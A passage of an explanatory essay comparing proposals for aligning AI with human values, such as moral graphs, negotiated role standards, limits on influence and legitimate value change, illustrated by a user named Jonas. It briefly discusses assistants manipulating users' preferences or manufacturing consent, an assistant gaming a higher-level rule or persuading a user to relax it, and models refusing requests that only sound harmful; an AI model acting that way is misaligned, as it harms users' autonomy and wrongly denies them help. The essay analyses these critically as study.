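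Klingefjord and colleagues tested the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans with three deliberately divisive questions, including how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not won. Some people who first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible found on reflection that they cared about the girl having a trusted, more experienced person to talk to, which their opponents could accept much more easily.

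These figures measure satisfaction with the process. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model to future work, so the figures don't show whether the process produces a better AI. The interviewer might also supply some of the values it records. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise this worry about other methods in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper by the same three researchers and many others. They note that after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to separate what the user wanted from what the AI suggested and the user accepted. The same could happen in an interview with a chatbot. However, people can read a values card and reject it, which they cannot do with values encoded in a reward model's weights.

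The later paper calls for "thick models of value", which record why people hold their values and how those values fit together. A ranking can't show whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. Plain-text instructions can be too vague. A model told to be helpful could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving answers. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

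Unlike a score, a values card could describe what Jonas pays attention to when he is with Mara. But Klingefjord and colleagues designed the cards for values that groups of people can share, so Mara would appear only as part of the context.

### Standards for a role

Tan and colleagues regard preferences as useful evidence of what people value but the wrong target for AI. They still see a place for reward functions. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they can usually weigh quality against cost or time against comfort, so a single score works well enough.

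For an assistant that helps someone with everything over many years, they instead propose the standard of what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what you want. It helps you make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, but doesn't claim to know which is best. It lets your values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people. If Jonas asked about the job abroad, it would help him decide without calculating which life scores higher, perhaps by finding out how often he could fly home and introducing him to people who had made the same move.

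Current practice already resembles guiding an AI by the standards of its role. In RLHF, developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they would want for themselves. Tan and colleagues conclude that RLHF already teaches models the standards of a role, and that describing it as learning human preferences is misleading.

The paper argues that the people a system affects should negotiate its standards. The usual alternative is to add up everyone's utilities, with a weight for each person. Suppose the assistant could choose a better present for Mara by reading her private messages, and that doing so would raise Jonas's utility by 5 and lower Mara's by 3. With equal weights, the total is higher if the assistant reads them. Under a negotiated standard, Mara could refuse, much as copyright holders could veto the use of their work in one of the paper's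 examples.

People may fail to agree on norms. Tan and colleagues suggest that designers could then use the norms people would have agreed to if they had bargained. They also argue that disagreement matters little when a system hardly affects outsiders, since each group can run its own. Finally, they expect people to agree on some norms more easily than on a way of weighing everyone's preferences. This last reply is the most persuasive. Relying on hypothetical bargains is riskier, because someone has to predict the outcome, and a company would be tempted to predict one that suits it.

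A fair negotiation can also produce bad norms. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, points out that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a legitimate process doesn't guarantee good results. Tan and colleagues partly answer this by requiring reasons that nobody could reasonably reject, but someone still has to decide which rejections are reasonable.

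### Limits on how an AI changes people

Tan and colleagues want an assistant to let values grow without manipulating them, but they acknowledge that it isn't obvious where to draw the line. Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran try to draw it in *Constructive Alignment*, which treats an AI's influence on people as something to control, not as a side effect. Their model resembles a DR-MDP, but it separates beliefs from preferences, and the AI's actions from the way designers present them:

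(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b their beliefs, a the AI's action and m the design of the interaction. Together, these five determine the probabilities of the next world state, preferences and beliefs. The assistant's suggestion of a phone call is part of a, while the app's practice of always listing calls first is part of m. Separating a from m helps show whether the learning algorithm or the designers caused a change in Jonas.

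The AI tries to improve the person's wellbeing over the whole course of events, as well as it can estimate it, while meeting five criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values | Jonas doesn't take on so much work to pay for trips with Mara that he has no time for them |
| Reflective endorsement | The person approves of how things went when looking back | At sixty, he is glad he spent his Sundays as he did |
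| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline | He doesn't come to like phone calls far more than he otherwise would have |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences don't grow | He doesn't come to believe wrongly that Mara is tired of walking |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The AI keeps more options open when it is less sure what the person wants | It doesn't let the lease on his flat lapse before he decides about the job |

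The paper gives formulas for all but the last criterion. For bounded influence, the AI measures at each step how far the person's expected preferences under its policy differ from those under the baseline. Each gap must stay below a limit, and their sum must stay within a budget.

These formulas need some repair. Suppose Jonas would rate phone calls at 2 under the baseline, and the assistant raises his rating to 4. The paper's limit is meant to control the speed of change, but the gap reaches 2 whether the change takes a week or a year. A lasting change also keeps using up the budget at every step, so a gap of 0.5 adds up to 26 over 52 weeks. And because the formula compares averages, the gap would be zero if the assistant was equally likely to make Jonas much fonder of Mara or much colder towards her. Designers could fix these problems by measuring how much the gap grows at each step and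 by comparing the full range of possible outcomes.

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the AI may have shaped the preferences people judge by. The limits on influence are meant to prevent this, but their success depends heavily on the size of the budget and the choice of baseline, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone who is becoming addicted. They argue that AI systems will influence people anyway, and that developers should state openly which influence they accept. That is a good reason to write such criteria down, but people still have to make the ethical decisions themselves.

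Distance may be the wrong thing to measure in any case, because a friendship can change someone enormously without anyone objecting, while even a small change is objectionable if it comes from deceit. Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023) therefore looks at how a change happens, and argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

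In her main example, Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects there is something in jazz he can't yet hear, so he keeps going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, so the difference in legitimacy must come from how they acquired it. Ammann proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and can slow it, stop it or change its course. A third person, Finley, watches the jazz videos that a recommender system keeps suggesting and becomes obsessed. Ammann places this case somewhere between the other two.

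Daniel resembles Callard's music student, but affection rarely grows so deliberately. Jonas never set out to become someone who needs Mara. Most of that change happened in the weeks after his father's funeral, when he was in no state to direct anything. He could have stopped seeing her, so the friendship passes that part of the test. But people also welcome some changes they can't stop halfway, such as those that come with having a child.

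A defender of Ammann's test could accept that it rules out some good changes in order to rule out manipulation. This tradeoff seems more reasonable for AI systems than for friends, because a company can profit from changing its users and can try the same technique on millions of them.

Ammann also uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse to explain how an AI could prevent legitimate change. People pay attention to what they value, and an explicit measure narrows that attention. If an assistant rated Jonas's friendships by hours spent together, he might start keeping track of the hours and stop noticing whether he had listened to his friends. He would then be less likely to discover what the measure left out. So even a function that described his values fairly well at first could keep him from developing better ones.

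Sharma and colleagues made a similar distinction when they searched conversations with Claude for distorted value judgements. Their instructions exclude cases where an AI helps someone express values they already held, where correcting a factual mistake changes someone's view, and where users keep a critical distance and reach their own conclusions. An automated system can apply these criteria to huge numbers of conversations, which makes them more practical than a general definition of legitimacy. But the system judges each conversation separately, so it would probably miss someone whom an AI had changed gradually over a year and who was happy with the result.

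### Could any formal account of values be enough?

Most of these proposals turn values, or the conditions for changing them, into something formal, such as a probability distribution, a graph or a limit. Spizzirri argues that optimising towards any formal representation of values can't by itself keep an AI aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. A February 2026 version of his paper makes a stronger claim than his argument about closure and combines three problems: facts about what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose, values conflict and have no common measure, and a widely used AI changes the world its designers wrote its values for.

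His best example of the last problem is consent. Developers train an assistant to get the user's approval before it does anything important. Over time the user grows attached to it, partly because training has favoured behaviour that makes users trust it. The user now approves things they would once have refused. The assistant still gets consent in the sense its developers intended, but nobody had needed to distinguish free approval from approval produced by a relationship with an AI before.

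Spizzirri thinks solving each problem depends on solving the others. Learning values from data requires the data to converge, but conflicting values prevent this. Weighing the values against each other requires a reason for choosing those weights, which the data can't provide. Any solution then goes out of date, and he says continual updating turns "a static trap into a moving trap". Preferences about how to settle conflicts don't help, because they are also values and can conflict too.

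The consent example is convincing, but the general conclusion is too strong. Spizzirri rejects methods that leave some options unranked. The system must eventually pick one, and he thinks this requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or constant deference to people. But Jonas also has to pick, and if he accepts the job without ranking it above staying, we don't conclude that he lacks values.

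Spizzirri prefers systems that develop values through interaction, as children do. He acknowledges that designers would still have to specify the training environment and what counts as success, and that verifying such values would be at least as hard as verifying specified ones. He hopes that experiments can make the risks manageable, but the experimenters would need some standard for good values. His more modest claim, that written specifications are useful safety measures but not a complete solution, is easier to accept.

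### What developers write down

Developers have partly moved from scores to written principles. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a chain of command for models that includes the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company says benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

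Models should keep to this chain even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. Instructions therefore have their own authority, whereas in an assistance game they are evidence of what the person wants. The Model Spec's preamble is meant to help when it is unclear how the spec applies.

The difference matters when instructions conflict. Suppose Jonas once asked his assistant to question him whenever he cancelled on Mara in a bad mood. If he now tells it to cancel their Sunday plans, an assistant that treats both requests as evidence of what he values has a reason to check with him first. But it might be too sure that it knows his values and ignore what he says. A chain of command reduces that risk, but the assistant still has to judge whether his earlier request covers this case.

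Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgement. The constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes, and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few cases where a mistake could be catastrophic. It says Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. This is a brief test of legitimate influence, and Claude has to work out how to apply it to each person.

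Edelman and colleagues doubt that such texts can guide a model reliably. They argue that developers can't predict how a model will combine several loosely worded principles, so each correction may cause new failures elsewhere. Developers, however, hope that a model will apply principles sensibly in new situations if it understands the reasons for them.

Spizzirri argues that training teaches a model which answers count as complying with a principle, not what the principle means. Edelman and colleagues treat it as an open question how reliably language models keep to the same values in different contexts, and whether larger models do so more reliably.

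Klingefjord and colleagues think a broad word such as "wise" could guide a model, which would apply its own understanding of the word in each context. But nobody would know which values the model was using, or whether it had picked up unfair biases from its training data. They think vague principles already lead models to make mistakes, such as refusing requests that only sound harmful.

### Has the fixed objective gone, or moved up a level?

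*Alignment as a Dynamic Process* considers AI systems whose aims change during their lifetime. It argues that the designers' task is then to create a "meta-function" that guides those aims towards a stable state in which the system behaves in line with human values. The aims vary, but the function that guides them does not. The other proposals also keep something fixed:

| Proposal | What can change | What stays fixed |
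|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | The machine's estimate of what the person wants | The initial guesses, the rule for learning from behaviour, and the goal of maximising the person's utility |
| Moral graph | The values and the links between them | The definition of "wiser" and the method for selecting values |
| Negotiated role standards | The standards | The conditions for a fair agreement |
| Constructive Alignment | The person's preferences and beliefs | The account of wellbeing, the five criteria and their limits |
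| Legitimate value change | The person's values | The test for legitimacy |
| Values that develop through interaction | The AI's values | The design of the training process and the criteria for success |
| Model Spec and constitution | How a model applies the text, and the text itself when the company revises it | The chain of command or the absolute prohibitions, and the company's authority to revise the text |

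Some of what is fixed here can be revised. People could renegotiate what makes an agreement fair, for example, but they would need some procedure for doing so. That is in one sense trivial, because every computer program follows some rule, so the objection that an AI still has a fixed rule is weak on its own. A country's procedure for amending its constitution may stay the same for centuries while its laws change completely.

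Specifying a fixed procedure instead of a fixed objective can help, because a procedure can work even if its author can't foresee the results. Nobody could have listed in advance everything Jonas and Mara would come to find funny, but a designer could have told an assistant to leave them free to work it out and not to deceive either of them. People who disagree about how to live may also find it easier to agree on a rule like this than on a ranking of ways to live.

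The benefit disappears if the AI maximises the higher-level rule as it would a reward. An assistant that earned points for every legitimate change in Jonas would have a reason to look for changes that passed the test, including any that the test wrongly allowed. A limit is safer than a target because the assistant gains nothing by doing more than the limit requires, although an assistant that is maximising something else may still look for gaps in it. Whether the AI maximises a rule or only has to stay within it probably matters more than whether the rule ever changes.

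Jonas might also change his mind about the rule and decide that he doesn't mind being shaped by his assistant. If he can relax the rule at any time, the assistant may have a reason to persuade him to. But if he can never relax it, his earlier self or a company controls him permanently. A sensible compromise would let him change the rule after a delay and after talking to someone the assistant hasn't influenced. This would make it harder for the assistant to determine the outcome, though it wouldn't settle whether the earlier or later Jonas has better judgement.

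All of this makes an AI harder to test, because if the standard can change along with the person, a company could describe almost any result as personal growth. Written principles are easier to test against. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. But a model can score high even if the principles in the Spec are wrong, and scores may stop being comparable when OpenAI revises it.

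Influence is harder to test than compliance because nobody can observe how Jonas would have changed without the assistant. But a company could measure average effects by giving a random selection of consenting users a version that made fewer suggestions. After a year, it could compare how often people in each group saw their friends, whom they turned to for advice, and whether their friends had noticed a change. The company would have to publish in advance which differences it would count as harm, so that it could not explain away a bad result. Those criteria would be fixed for the length of the trial, but they would not be the assistant's training objective.
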